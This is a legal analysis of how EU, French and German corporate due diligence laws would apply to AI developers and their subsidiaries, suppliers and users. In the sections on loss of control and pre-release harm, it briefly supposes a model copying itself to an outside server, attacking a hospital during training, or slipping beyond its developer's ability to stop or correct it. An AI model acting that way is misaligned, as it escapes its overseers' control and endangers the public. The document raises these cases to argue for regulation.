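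National legislatures have some freedom to correct this. The directive lists the provisions from which national law may not diverge, and Article 2, which sets the thresholds, is not among them. A member state can therefore apply the duties to smaller companies. States with older due diligence laws can also narrow them, because Recital 35 of the amending law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lets them adjust their scope to match the directive. If Germany adopted the EU figures, its law would no longer cover the invented group either.

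A national law for AI parents that also changed the due diligence steps would be riskier. Recital 38 permits national due diligence rules for specific products, services or situations, partly to deal with emerging risks, but not rules for an entire sector. A government could describe models above a computing threshold as a specific product, but a developer would reply that the law regulates the whole frontier AI industry, and the question might end up before the EU's Court of Justice. It would be safer to legislate at EU level, or to copy the directive's steps and lower only its threshold.

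### Why headcount measures AI developers badly

The directive covers only very large companies because, according to Recital 37, they have the most influence over their value chains, the greatest impact on people and the environment, and the most resources for due diligence. For a clothing or car company, the number of employees is a rough guide to all three.

Headcount is a much poorer guide to the harm an AI developer can do. The harm from a faulty model depends on its capabilities and on how many people use it, and a developer can add ten million users without hiring many staff. The current EU thresholds of €1.5bn in turnover and 5,000 employees work out at €300,000 per employee. The invented group earns €1.6m per employee, so at that rate it would reach 5,000 employees only when its turnover was €8bn. By then it could have been selling its models to hospitals, banks and power companies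 for years.

AI developers also get a lot of their work from people they do not employ. They rent data centres, hire outside testers and pay freelancers or specialist firms to rate a model's answers. German law leaves freelancers out of the headcount. The European Union's directive counts people in non-standard employment if they meet the Court of Justice's criteria for a worker, which could include some data labellers, but it does not count the staff of an outside firm. A half-time employee counts as one person in Germany and as half a person under the directive. Developers also increasingly use their own models for programming and research, so headcount may become a worse measure each year of how much a developer can do.

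Headcount still has some advantages as a threshold. A company knows how many people it employs, but it can argue at length about where it earned its revenue or how much computation it used. Headcount is harder for an outsider to check. As CGT points out, an outsider checking a French group's total must identify every direct and indirect subsidiary, in France and abroad, and count the employees in each. Requiring a minimum number of employees also spares a small company that has one very profitable year. But a two-year rule deals with most of that problem, and a company with €2.4bn in turnover can afford to hire people for due diligence.

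A law covering AI groups should probably drop the employee test. Turnover is a better test but not sufficient, since a company may spend billions on training before it sells anything. A drafter could apply the duty to the ultimate parent if the group exceeds a threshold for either turnover or annual spending on AI research and computing, the measure that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. Exceeding one threshold would be enough, whereas the EU test covers European companies only if they exceed both the employee and turnover thresholds, which is why it misses the invented group.

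### Five real developers

Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American, so the CSDDD applies to each only if its group's revenue in the EU exceeds €1.5bn a year. That is about $1.73bn at an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. Dividing this by a group's total revenue gives the share that would have to come from the EU for the law to apply.

Alphabet and Microsoft publish audited accounts. The latest revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are unaudited run rates from press reports. A run rate projects a recent period's revenue over a year. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70bn. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65bn by the end of July.

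| Developer | Revenue | Kind of figure | Share needed from the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $350bn, 2024 | Audited annual revenue | 0.5% |
| Microsoft | $282bn, year to June 2025 | Audited annual revenue | 0.6% |
| OpenAI | About $70bn | Unaudited run rate | 2.5% |
| Anthropic | More than $65bn | Unaudited run rate | 2.7% |

Alphabet and Microsoft would certainly be within scope. Alphabet earned 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and EU countries account for much of that region's economy. OpenAI and Anthropic would very probably be within scope too. Their full-year 2026 revenue will be lower than their reported run rates, which come from late in a year of rapid growth. But even if it were half those figures, they would need only about 5% of it to come from the EU to be within scope.

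The timing makes the directive more likely to cover them. For a foreign company, the test uses revenue from the financial year before the last one. When national laws start to apply in July 2029, the last financial year for a developer whose accounts follow the calendar year will be 2028, so the test year will be 2027. Under the two-year rule, the first assessment will probably cover 2026 and 2027. OpenAI would have had trouble meeting the same threshold with its 2024 revenue.

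The main uncertainty is what counts as turnover in the EU. Article 3 defines a foreign company's turnover by the accounting rules the company uses, but gives no method for deciding where a sale took place. If a German bank pays Microsoft for access to an OpenAI model, the accounting treatment may determine whether OpenAI records the bank's whole payment or only the share it receives from Microsoft. A US company might also sign contracts with European customers through an office outside the EU. When the amendment was adopted, France insisted in a statement to the Council of the EU that non-European companies must not be able to circumvent the directive through the calculation of turnover. A drafter could settle most of the question by counting revenue according to where the final customer is.

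By contrast, Mistral is a French company, so the share of its revenue from the EU is irrelevant. For the directive to cover it, it would need more than 5,000 employees as well as €1.5bn in worldwide turnover. It employed several hundred people in 2025, so neither the directive nor the French law comes close to covering it. Size thresholds are partly meant to exempt companies like Mistral, which is far smaller than its American competitors. But it could grow to the size of the invented group and still have no due diligence duties.

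The two national laws do little about the American groups. The French law could bind a French subsidiary, but only one large enough to reach the employee threshold without counting its parent's employees. In Germany, a local company with 1,000 employees would have to examine its own business and its suppliers. That would cover the parent's laboratory in San Francisco only if the laboratory supplied the German company, which would then have to check its own parent with very little power to make it change anything.

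### What counts as control

Once a law applies to a parent, the next question is which companies are its subsidiaries. The French plan must cover every company that the parent controls, directly or indirectly, under the accounting rule in French Business Law's *Article L233-16 of the French Commercial Code*, an English translation. The parent has what the article calls exclusive control if one of these conditions is met:

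- it holds a majority of the votes, directly or through other companies;
- it has appointed most of the board for two successive financial years;
- a contract or the company's articles give it the right to exercise a dominant influence.

Under the second condition, the law presumes that the parent appointed the board if it held more than 40% of the votes during those two years and nobody else held more. An investor with 42% of an AI company whose other shareholders are scattered would therefore probably control it.

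These tests are fairly predictable, since an accountant applies the same ones when preparing the group's accounts. The German test is less predictable. Under section 2(6) of the LkSG, a subsidiary belongs to the parent's "own business area" only if the parent exercises a decisive influence on it. CSR in Deutschland says that this must be assessed by considering all the business, staff, organisational and legal ties between the two companies together. A large majority shareholding points towards decisive influence, as do a group-wide compliance system, control over the subsidiary's key processes, shared personnel and a similar line of business.

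A German parent may have to count a subsidiary's German employees towards the threshold without having to treat the subsidiary as part of its own business, because the counting rule does not require decisive influence. If the parent finds a violation in a foreign subsidiary over which it has decisive influence, it must usually end the violation. If the subsidiary is only a direct supplier, the parent may instead adopt a plan with a timetable for ending or reducing the violation. The parent has no duty to examine a subsidiary if it lacks decisive influence over it and the subsidiary does not supply it, directly or indirectly.

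Like negligence law, the German list of signs gives a parent some reason to keep its distance, because a cautious parent can avoid two of the signs, group-wide compliance and control of key processes. The test in the guidance is whether the parent is *able* to exert influence under the applicable law, which reduces the problem, but the Act itself refers to a parent that "exercises" influence, and a court might take that word literally. *Route plan German Supply Chain Due Diligence Act* (2022), a chart by the law firm Taylor Wessing, records the view that in groups with several layers only the ultimate parent can exercise decisive influence, and marks it as disputed. If that view is right, a company in the middle of a group could disclaim responsibility for the subsidiaries below it.

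The CSDDD handles this better. It takes its definition of a controlled undertaking from an older EU directive on listed companies. A parent controls a company if it has a majority of the votes, alone or through an agreement with other shareholders, or if it is a shareholder with the right to appoint or remove most of the board. It also controls the company if it can exercise a dominant influence, whether or not it does.

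A law for AI groups should copy the last part. Under the EU definition, the hypothetical parent controls its wholly owned Gulf subsidiary even if it leaves every decision about training to local managers. It also does under the French definition, because it holds all the votes. Under the German definition, the parent could dispute that it has control, but it would probably lose because it owns all the shares and the two companies are in similar businesses.

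### When one company may do another's due diligence

A parent's duty to examine its subsidiaries is different from a duty a subsidiary owes in its own right. Suppose a US developer has an Irish sales company with 6,000 employees and €20bn in turnover. The directive would apply to both, but it would be wasteful for the Irish company to repeat the parent's assessment of the same models.

Article 6 therefore allows the parent to carry out the subsidiary's duties if this ensures effective compliance. The two companies must cooperate and share the necessary information. The subsidiary must follow the parent's due diligence policy, adapted where its own business requires, and its policies must state clearly which tasks the parent performs. Where necessary, the subsidiary must still take its own measures against harm, provide remedies and consult the people affected. It also remains subject to its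 national supervisor and to civil liability, even when the parent carries out its duties.

This suits an AI group quite well, since the engineers who understand a model's faults probably work for the parent or the company that trained it, not for the Irish sales office. The article would change nothing for the invented group, even with a US parent, as long as the UK and Gulf subsidiaries are too small to have duties of their own. The parent's duty would cover them anyway.

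In France, a subsidiary that exceeds the thresholds does not need its own plan if the company controlling it publishes and carries out one that covers the whole group. The law defines control more broadly for this exemption than for the contents of the plan. Under French Business Law's *Article L233-3*, a holder of more than 40% of the votes is presumed to have control, without a two-year wait, if nobody holds more, and people who act in concert can control a company jointly. Using two definitions in one short law makes mistakes more likely, and there is no obvious reason for an AI statute to do the same.

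Under German guidance, a parent and subsidiary that are both covered by the LkSG must in principle perform the duties separately if the parent lacks decisive influence over the subsidiary. The subsidiary may adopt the parent's training or policy statement, but it must adapt them where necessary and take responsibility for them itself.

### When a holding company is exempt

The directive allows an ultimate parent to apply for an exemption if its main activity is holding shares and it takes no management, operational or financial decisions affecting the group or any subsidiary. The parent must designate a subsidiary in the EU to perform its duties, including those concerning the rest of the group. That subsidiary must have the means and legal authority to do this, in particular the power to obtain information from the other companies in the group. The supervisory authority decides whether the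 conditions are met, and the parent remains jointly liable if the subsidiary fails to perform those duties.

Few parents of AI developers could meet these conditions. A board that approves a €500m computing budget for its training subsidiary, for example, has taken a financial decision affecting that subsidiary. If the invented group placed a new holding company above the present parent, the present parent could become the designated subsidiary and keep the duty, since it is in the EU and already runs the group. The exemption would be more dangerous if the group designated a small EU sales company, which might have formal legal authority but no one able to judge whether a training run was safe. An AI version should require the designated company to have technical staff and the power to stop a run.

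German law has no equivalent exemption. According to CSR in Deutschland, a holding company counts as the parent if it has the form of a commercial company and is the highest company in the German part of the group, even if it has no decisive influence over the companies below it.

### Foundations and founders

OpenAI is unusual in that a non-profit foundation controls its business. After the restructuring that OpenAI announced in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the business and had the right to appoint and remove its directors. Anthropic has a trust that can elect most of its board. Bodies like these have the final say over who runs the developer, so it matters whether the law counts them as parents.

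Foundations and trusts probably do not count as companies under the directive. Article 3 defines a company by listing business forms, such as the public and private limited company, and including comparable forms in other countries. European foundations and trusts are not on these lists, though it is arguable whether a US non-profit corporation is a comparable form. If OpenAI's foundation is not a company, the business company below it becomes the ultimate parent, because no other *company* controls it. The duty then covers the business company and everything it controls. This result is tolerable, but the foundation would breach no due diligence duty if it dismissed a board for refusing to release an unsafe model.

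Under the German guidance, an association or foundation counts as an enterprise only if it is predominantly engaged in economic activity, while a non-profit limited liability company always counts. A foundation that only appoints directors would probably fall outside the law, and the parent would be the highest German business below it.

A larger gap arises when one founder owns two AI companies, each just below the threshold, with no common holding company. The directive treats each company as its own ultimate parent and doesn't combine them when applying the threshold. The US state AI laws avoid this problem by treating companies with a shared controller as affiliates. An AI due diligence law could do the same. It could also define a parent as any person or legal body that controls a developer, perhaps with lighter duties for a foundation that has no staff.

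### Large minority stakes and joint ventures

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company after the 2025 restructuring, slightly more than the OpenAI foundation did. That is far below a majority and below the 40% at which French law presumes control, and the foundation had the right to appoint the directors. Unless a contract gave Microsoft a dominant influence, OpenAI would not be its subsidiary under the French or EU tests. The German test would require the two to be affiliated enterprises and Microsoft to have a decisive influence over OpenAI.

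It seems right that a 27% investor should not have to supervise a developer as if it owned the company. Such an investor may still have real influence, for example because it supplies the developer's computing power. The due diligence laws deal with this influence through business relationships. A drafter should not stretch the definition of control to include every powerful investor, because that would make it hard to tell which of several shareholders had to act.

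Joint ventures are harder to cover. Article L233-16 separates exclusive control from joint control, where a few shareholders run a business together and decide by agreement. The French vigilance law refers only to the paragraph on exclusive control. If two companies each hold half the votes and share the right to appoint the board, neither has to include the venture in its plan as a controlled company. This part of a French plan would probably not have covered the Fundão dam, since BHP and Vale each owned half of the company that ran it.

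The invented parent could use the same structure by selling half of the Gulf subsidiary to a local state fund and agreeing that each owner must approve every important decision. Under the French test, the parent would no longer control the company that trains its models. The EU result is less certain because a court would have to decide whether the parent's remaining rights gave it a dominant influence, but a genuine veto on each side would count against that finding.

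The venture may still be covered as a supplier. European Union law counts product development among the upstream activities that a company must examine, so the duty would cover a venture that trains models for the parent's products. It might not cover a venture that trains models for itself and sells them to others. An AI statute should impose the full duty on each company with joint control, and let the partners agree on how to divide the tasks. Otherwise a group could avoid the duty for its most dangerous work by selling a half share in the subsidiary that does it.

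### A newly bought company

In September 2026, according to The Next Web, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download AI models, for $12.93bn. A company normally becomes the buyer's subsidiary only on completion, when the buyer gains control by receiving the shares and their votes. Competition law often forbids the buyer to start running the business before then. Until completion, Nvidia would have to examine Hugging Face only if Hugging Face were already a business partner covered by the duty.

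A buyer has control under both the French and the EU tests from the day it holds all the votes. The directive has no waiting period for a subsidiary that joins a group already within its scope, although the same 2026 amendments allow one for sustainability reporting. There, a parent may leave a newly acquired company out until the next financial year, since integrating it takes time (recital 19). For due diligence, a company must take only those measures that are reasonably available to it, which gives a new owner some allowance for the first few months. The German Act requires an extra risk analysis whenever a company must expect a significant change in its risks, and buying an AI developer would surely qualify.

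A year's grace would be too long for an AI group, because a subsidiary could finish and release a new model in that time. A more workable rule would give the parent perhaps six months for a full assessment, but require it to find out within days of completing the acquisition which models the new subsidiary is training, who can halt the training and whether any safety tests are overdue.

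## Choosing which harms, suppliers and customers the duty covers

Once a parent knows which subsidiaries it answers for, it needs to know which harms to look for and whether to look beyond the group. Due diligence laws define both the harms and the outside businesses that the duty covers, and a case can fall outside the duty under either definition. Suppose a police force uses the invented group's model to track journalists. The law may list privacy as a protected right, but if it doesn't cover customers, the parent doesn't have to examine how the police use the model.

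### An open clause or a list of rights

France's Parliament chose not to list the rights that its vigilance law covers. A company's vigilance plan must deal with serious harm to human rights and fundamental freedoms, to people's health and safety, and to the environment. In its *Jugement rendu le 25 Juin 2026* (2026), the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris had to decide how far this clause extends in a climate case against the oil company TotalEnergies. The court concluded from the parliamentary record that the clause covers every fundamental right in France's constitutional texts and international commitments, without limit. It also quoted a parliamentary committee, which had answered the complaint that this is too broad by saying that a company owes only reasonable measures and may choose them itself.

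Germany's LkSG lists the harms it covers. Section 2 contains eleven specific prohibitions, most of them about work, such as child labour, forced labour, unsafe workplaces and withholding a fair wage. Others deal with pollution that harms people's food, water or health, unlawful evictions and violence by security guards. A twelfth, general prohibition covers other conduct that is obviously unlawful and can directly impair a protected right in a particularly serious way. The purely environmental duties come from three treaties, on mercury, persistent chemicals and hazardous waste.

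The annex to the CSDDD is longer. It names the rights to life, liberty and privacy as well as labour rights, and it has its own environmental prohibitions. Article 3 also covers some rights that are not on the list but appear in the human rights treaties named in the annex. Such a right counts if a company could abuse it, the abuse directly impairs an interest that the treaty protects, and the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk.

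The table applies these definitions to five kinds of harm from AI. It leaves aside for now who causes the harm.

| Harm | French clause | LkSG list | CSDDD annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass casualties | Yes, as harm to health and safety | Mostly through the general prohibition | Yes, under the right to life |
| Cyberattack on a hospital | Yes | Mostly through the general prohibition | Yes, if it endangers patients |
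| Surveillance | Yes, as harm to a fundamental freedom | Only through the general prohibition | Yes, under the right to privacy |
| Harm to data workers | Yes, if serious | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control before anyone is hurt | Yes, as a risk of serious harm | Only if a violation is sufficiently probable | Only if it threatens a protected right |

Data workers, who label images or rate a model's answers, are the easiest group to cover because these laws were written in response to labour abuses. Someone who looks at violent images all day may suffer psychological harm, and the German prohibition on unsafe work expressly covers a failure to prevent excessive mental fatigue.

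Mass casualties and cyberattacks fit the German list poorly. Knowingly selling a model to criminals would be obviously unlawful, but a developer that tested its model too little could reply that experts disagree about how much testing is enough, so its conduct was not *obviously* unlawful.

The EU definition covers harm to people, including the hospital's patients, but probably not the hospital's repair bill, because the annex relies on the two main UN human rights covenants, which contain no general right to property. The French clause may go further, because France's constitution protects property, but no court appears to have applied the vigilance law to a purely financial loss.

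Loss of control is difficult for a different reason. A model that copies itself to an outside server may not have hurt anyone yet. All three laws are preventive, so a risk of harm can be enough. But under the LkSG, a risk exists only when actual circumstances make a violation sufficiently probable, and a developer could dispute that probability for an event with few precedents. Under the directive, a supervisor would have to show how the escaped model could lead to a violation of a protected right, for example through an attack on a hospital.

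The 2026 amendments to the CSDDD created another problem with covering rare disasters. Article 8 now requires an in-depth assessment only in areas where harm is "most likely to occur and most severe". If the invented group estimates a 1% chance each year that one of its models will contribute to 5,000 deaths, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. But such a disaster isn't among the most likely harms, so a company that reads the article as requiring both conditions could leave it out. A supervisor could reply that the directive elsewhere weighs severity and likelihood against each other. A drafter could avoid the dispute by replacing "and" with "or".

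An open clause is probably better for AI, since a legislature can't predict what the next models will be able to do. But the Constitutional Council struck out the French fine largely because terms such as "human rights" were too vague a basis for punishment. An AI law could therefore use an open clause for the duty itself and for court orders, and reserve fines for failures to guard against a short list of named events. These could include mass injury, a major cyberattack, theft of a model, and the group's loss of its ability to stop or correct a model, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

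### How far the duty extends to suppliers

The French law covers subcontractors and suppliers in an "established commercial relationship", and only their activities connected with it. French commercial lawyers already used the phrase for dealings regular and stable enough for both sides to expect them to continue. A supplier's own supplier normally has no such relationship with the parent. The European Commission borrowed the phrase for its first draft of the directive, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)71* (2022) shows, but the final text omits it. One objection to this test is that a company can avoid the duty by keeping its dealings short and changing suppliers often. An AI developer that hired a different testing firm for each release might never have an established relationship with any of them.

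The LkSG requires a company to analyse the risks at its direct suppliers every year. A direct supplier has a contract to provide goods or services that the company needs for its own product or service. The company must examine an indirect supplier only once it has "substantiated knowledge", meaning actual indications that a violation there is possible. A credible press report or a complaint could be enough. The company must then analyse the risk without delay and take measures against it. If a company inserts an intermediary just to make a direct supplier indirect, the supplier still counts as direct.

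Upstream, the EU directive's "chain of activities" includes every business partner whose work is related to producing the company's goods or providing its services, from extracting raw materials to developing the product. The partner does not need a contract or a lasting relationship with the company.

The invented group rents its data centre from an operator. The operator buys chips from a designer, which has them made by a manufacturer that uses imported minerals. If the French law applied, it would normally cover only the operator. The German law would require the parent to analyse the operator every year and to investigate the other businesses after a credible warning. This assumes the parent has decisive influence over the Gulf subsidiary that signed the lease. Otherwise, the operator might also count as an indirect supplier. The EU directive would cover all these businesses from the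 start.

### Whether the amended directive stops at direct partners

Commentators disagree about whether the 2026 amendments limited the CSDDD to direct partners. The confusion probably arose because the Commission proposed that limit for most cases in 2025, but Parliament and the Council did not adopt it.

The amended Article 8 requires a company to look across its own operations, its subsidiaries and its business partners in the chain of activities. Under Article 3, business partners include indirect partners, which have no contract with the company but whose work is related to its operations, products or services. When harm is equally likely or equally severe in several areas, Article 8 also allows the company to begin with those involving direct partners. That permission would be pointless if the duty excluded indirect partners, so the duty still extends to them.

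The European Union's amending directive reduced how much a company has to find out. The assessment now has two stages. In the first, called scoping, the company uses only reasonably available information to identify the general areas where serious harm is most likely. It does not have to examine each partner separately, and according to recital 39, it should not normally send partners any questions at this stage.

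In the second stage, the company examines the areas it has identified in depth. It may then ask partners for information, within these limits:

- it may ask only for information that is necessary;
- it may ask a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only if it cannot reasonably get the information in another way;
- where several partners have the information, it should, if reasonable, start with those where harm is most likely.

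A partner can usually refuse to reveal a trade secret. Article 5 makes an exception for the identity of other business partners and for essential information needed to identify harm, if the request is necessary and duly justified. A partner never has to disclose classified information or anything else that would endanger a state's essential security interests.

These rules protect small suppliers from the long questionnaires that large customers send them, but they are less helpful for an AI developer. A testing firm with 60 employees may be the only business that knows how a model behaved in a test, yet the developer may have to show that it tried other sources before asking the firm. A government laboratory that tested whether the model could help with weapons could withhold the most important result. Scoping is also difficult because information about a new model's dangerous abilities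 may not exist until somebody tests for them.

Getting information is easier inside the group. The limits on requests apply to business partners, and Article 5 entitles companies to share information within their group for due diligence. A parent that controls its Gulf subsidiary can order it to run a test and hand over the results, so the parent should not be able to argue that this information was not reasonably available.

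### Distributors and users under the EU directive

The chain of activities is much shorter downstream. It includes businesses that distribute, transport or store a company's product only if they do so for the company or on its behalf, and it does not include the people who use the product. The directive also excludes distribution if the product is subject to EU export controls and a government has authorised the export. Some spyware and surveillance equipment is subject to those controls, so the directive excludes part of the trade that most interests human rights groups.

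It is also unclear when AI counts as a "product". A customer who uses a model over the internet is probably buying a service, so a firm that resells that access may not be distributing a product. The answer might be different for a distributor that sells robots or phones with the model installed.

The Commission's 2022 draft had gone further by including the use and disposal of a product in its definition of the value chain. Human rights and digital rights groups campaigned for the final directive to cover the users of technology. They argued mainly that a surveillance system does its harm after the sale, and that the UN Guiding Principles extend to harm directly linked to a company's products, whether a supplier or a customer causes it. Opponents argued that a seller cannot supervise everyone who buys from it, and legislators left users out.

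The objection is reasonable for a company that sells laptops through shops, but weaker for an AI developer that runs the model on its own servers, receives every request and can close an account in minutes. A law that covered the mines supplying minerals for chips but not the use of the finished model would leave out the part of the chain where the developer often has the most influence.

### The TotalEnergies judgment

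The French law does not mention customers either. In the TotalEnergies case, the Paris court had to decide whether a parent must still deal with harm from customers' ordinary use of its products.

The dispute began in October 2018, when associations and local authorities complained that TotalEnergies' first vigilance plan did not deal with climate change. They gave the company formal notice in June 2019 and sued in January 2020. A judge declared the whole action inadmissible in 2023. In 2024, the Paris Court of Appeal let four associations, including Sherpa, proceed and allowed the City of Paris to join them.

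By the trial in February 2026, TotalEnergies' plan covered emissions from its own sites and from the energy it buys, which came to 34 million tonnes in 2024. The plan did not cover the company's 342 million tonnes of scope 3 emissions, which come mostly from customers burning its oil and gas.

The claimants wanted a full map of the resulting climate risks and cuts in production. Their main claim would have required TotalEnergies to reduce its oil production, or the related emissions, by 37% by 2030 and 87% by 2050, compared with 2010. The company would also have had to stop developing new oil and gas fields on which it had not yet taken a final investment decision. The claimants asked for a penalty of 0.01% of the company's average annual turnover for each day of delay.

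TotalEnergies argued that Parliament had passed the law in response to Rana Plaza to address specific risks that a company can control, and that climate change, a global problem with many causes, is not such a risk. It also argued that its customers' emissions result from the customers' own activities. The public prosecutor, who joined the case to give an opinion, agreed that the law did not cover climate change.

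The judges rejected both arguments. They gave the word "environment" its widest meaning, but added that a company has to address only its own contribution to climate change, and that it must make proper efforts but does not have to achieve a particular result.

On customers, the judges started from the wording of the law, which covers harm "resulting from" a company's activities. They reasoned that, in ordinary French, one thing results from another if it is a consequence or effect of it. They then considered how closely producing oil is linked to burning it. In their reasoning, once a company has extracted, refined and sold a barrel, somebody will inevitably burn it and release a calculable amount of carbon dioxide, and it makes no difference to the climate where or when that happens. They cited the UK Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Finch*, in which the court reasoned the same way about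 an oil site in Surrey.

The judges also relied on TotalEnergies' influence over its customers' emissions, which the company had acknowledged it could affect through its investments and the mix of energy it sells. They therefore treated these emissions as an effect of the group's own activity, so it no longer mattered that the law does not mention customers.

The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris gave TotalEnergies six months from formal service of the judgment to add scope 3 emissions, and measures to address them, to its risk map. The deadline is late December 2026 at the earliest. The judges set no emissions target and prescribed no specific measures, because Parliament had left that choice to companies. They also imposed no daily penalty. They postponed their review of any measures the company adds and of a separate claim to prevent ecological damage under the Civil Code, and set a procedural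 hearing for 21 January 2027. TotalEnergies must pay each of the five claimants €20,000 towards its costs.

The law firm Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) reports that TotalEnergies announced an appeal on 27 July 2026. The appeal does not suspend the order, but the Court of Appeal could still reject the reasoning about customers.

### Applying the reasoning to users of AI

The judges examined the strength of the causal link on the facts, so the judgment does not make a company responsible for everything its customers do. Oil causes harm in normal use, and every barrel adds to it. Some AI products do too. If a developer sells a police force a system to recognise faces in crowds, the police will use it to identify people, and the effect on those people's privacy follows quite directly from the sale. The same may be true of a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in a small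 but known share of conversations.

Deliberate misuse fits the reasoning less well. Most people who use a general-purpose model do no harm with it, and an attack on a hospital requires someone to decide to commit a crime. The developer can still foresee such attacks. If a model has 100 million users and one in a million tries to carry out a serious cyberattack with it, the developer should expect about 100 attempts, even though it can't tell in advance who will make them. A French court that followed the TotalEnergies judgment might well require the parent to include this risk in its plan, since the parent would then owe only reasonable measures. The court would be going much further if it held that a particular attack resulted from the parent's activity and awarded damages for it.

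Misuse of AI is also harder to measure than emissions from oil. TotalEnergies had published its scope 3 emissions since 2016, and anyone can calculate roughly how much carbon dioxide a barrel of oil will release. An AI developer can count the requests its filters block and the accounts it closes, but not the misuse it fails to notice.

The comparison with oil companies helps the claimants on the question of influence, because a developer that hosts its own model can block a request, suspend a customer or withdraw the model, whereas an oil company cannot take back a barrel it has sold. The developer loses much of this influence if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone can then run a copy. Its influence is then mostly limited to the decision to publish and the safety work it does beforehand, much as an oil company's influence lies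 mainly in deciding what to extract.

Debevoise points out that the judges used TotalEnergies' own publications to establish that it could manage its customers' emissions. An AI developer's publications could be used against it in the same way. If it describes catastrophic risks in the framework that the US state laws require, it would struggle to claim in another document that those risks are unrelated to its activities.

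The argument about customers is unnecessary when a model does harm before its release. If the Gulf subsidiary's model attacks a hospital during training, the harm results from the subsidiary's own activity, so the French clause covers it.

The reasoning would be harder to apply under the CSDDD. Article 8 covers harm from a company's own operations, so a claimant could argue that customers' use of a model is an effect of those operations. But EU legislators defined the downstream part of the chain and left users out, whereas the French law does not address the point. A court might conclude that the claimant was trying to bring back users whom the legislators had decided to exclude. An AI law should therefore refer expressly to foreseeable use and misuse. It could require continuous monitoring of a model the group hosts, and a thorough assessment before the group publishes a model it will no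 longer control.

### Biometric identity in Kenya

Before the TotalEnergies judgment, the clearest attempt to use the French law against a technology company over a customer's conduct was the case against IDEMIA, a French maker of biometric equipment. In 2018, IDEMIA agreed to supply the Kenyan government with hardware for a national digital identity system, known as NIIMS or Huduma Namba, that would give each person a number they would need to use public services.

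Human rights groups objected that the system lacked safeguards for personal data and could exclude people who have long struggled to obtain official documents. In 2020 a Kenyan court ordered the government to set up a constitutionally sound framework before starting the system. The Kenya Human Rights Commission, the Nubian Rights Forum and the French organisation Data Rights sent IDEMIA formal notices in January 2021 and April 2022 and sued it in Paris that July, according to the Commission's *NGOs and IDEMIA agree to vigilance plan improvements in settlement*. The Nubian Rights Forum represents a Kenyan minority that expected to be among those excluded.

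The three organisations argued that IDEMIA had not carried out human rights due diligence on the contract, and that its plan would not stop governments from using its products to discriminate against minorities. They asked the court to order a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks, according to Biometric Update's *NGOs sue Idemia for failing to consider human rights risks*. IDEMIA disputed the claim.

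The case ended in mediation, without a judgment. IDEMIA agreed to amend its vigilance plan, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenyan NGOs and IDEMIA settle over digital ID systems human rights risks* describes the changes as stronger safeguards against harm from governments' use of its products. The two sides did not agree on the provisions about exclusion, one of the main complaints, and the Kenya Human Rights Commission's legal officer called the result "still far from what we hoped for". Clifford Chance's *French duty of vigilance* (2025) dates the settlement to 2023 and describes it as the only similar one before an agreement the firm reported in 2025.

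Because IDEMIA settled, no court decided whether its duty extended to what the Kenyan government did with the equipment. The TotalEnergies reasoning would now help claimants in a similar case, at least on privacy, since a machine for recording fingerprints has little other use. It would help less with exclusion from public services, because that depends on a government's decision to make the identity number compulsory. Still, a company that sells equipment for a national identity system knows its customer and the system's purpose, and it can ask about safeguards before signing the contract, which most AI developers cannot do with an anonymous user.

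### An AI developer's partners

The next table applies the three laws to the invented group's partners, as if each law covered the parent. "If established" means the French law covers the partner only if the relationship is regular and stable. "After a warning" means the company must act once it has substantiated knowledge.

| Partner | French law | LkSG | CSDDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator or cloud supplier | If established | Yes | Yes |
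| Chip designer that sells only to that operator | Normally no | After a warning | Yes |
| Data-labelling firm | If established | Yes | Yes |
| The labelling firm's subcontractor | Normally no | After a warning | Yes |
| Outside tester under contract | If established, so doubtful for a single job | Probably | Yes, as part of product development |
| Academic or government tester without a contract | No | Probably not | Probably not |
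| Firm that resells access to the model | Not as a supplier | No | Only if access counts as a product and the firm acts on the group's behalf |
| Business customer or individual user | Not as a supplier, but perhaps as an effect of the group's own activity | No | No, unless a court adopts the TotalEnergies reasoning |

For a partner on the covered side of this table, the parent must look only for the harms in the law's definition. With a chip supplier, these might be pollution or forced labour in a mine, and with a labelling firm, low pay or psychological harm. Those are familiar subjects for due diligence, but it is less clear that a cloud supplier's poor security counts. If thieves copied a dangerous model from the supplier's servers, the theft itself would mainly harm the developer, and others would be hurt only if someone then used the model against them. That is one reason to include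 model theft among the named events in an AI law.

A similar doubt applies to an outside tester, which may give its employees excellent working conditions and still overlook a serious fault in the model. That fault is in the group's product, so the parent can't fully separate checking the tester from checking its own work. A drafter should require the parent to consider whether the tester is competent and independent, as well as whether it respects its workers' rights.

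Leaving out testers that have no contract with the group, such as universities or government institutes, creates a smaller gap than it seems. A parent usually has no power to make them do anything. But if one of them warns the group about a fault, the parent has information about its own model, and its duty to examine its own operations and subsidiaries covers how it responds.

The laws can also affect a developer that is too small for them to cover. If a large German manufacturer needs the invented group's model to provide its own service, the group is the manufacturer's direct supplier under the LkSG. The manufacturer must include the group in its yearly risk analysis and may ask for contractual promises about how the group treats its data workers. This gives some protection where the parent has no duty, but it depends on a customer that knows far less about the model than the parent does.

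## Writing the vigilance plan and carrying it out

Once a parent knows which companies and harms its duty covers, it has to look for the risks, act on them and be able to show that it did. Under the French law it does this through a vigilance plan, which it publishes with a report on how it carried the plan out. The law lists five elements the plan must contain but explains none in detail. It lets the government add detail by decree, but the French postal company La Poste complained in *Duty of vigilance* (2024) that no decree specified how to apply the law. Judges have therefore had to interpret the five elements, mostly in a case against La Poste.

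### The five elements and their counterparts

The LkSG and the CSDDD require similar work, although neither uses the term vigilance plan.

| Step | French law | LkSG | CSDDD, as amended | Which requires most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk map | Identify, analyse and rank the risks | Analyse the risks every year and after a significant change | Find the general areas of serious risk, then examine them in depth | LkSG on frequency, CSDDD on indirect suppliers |
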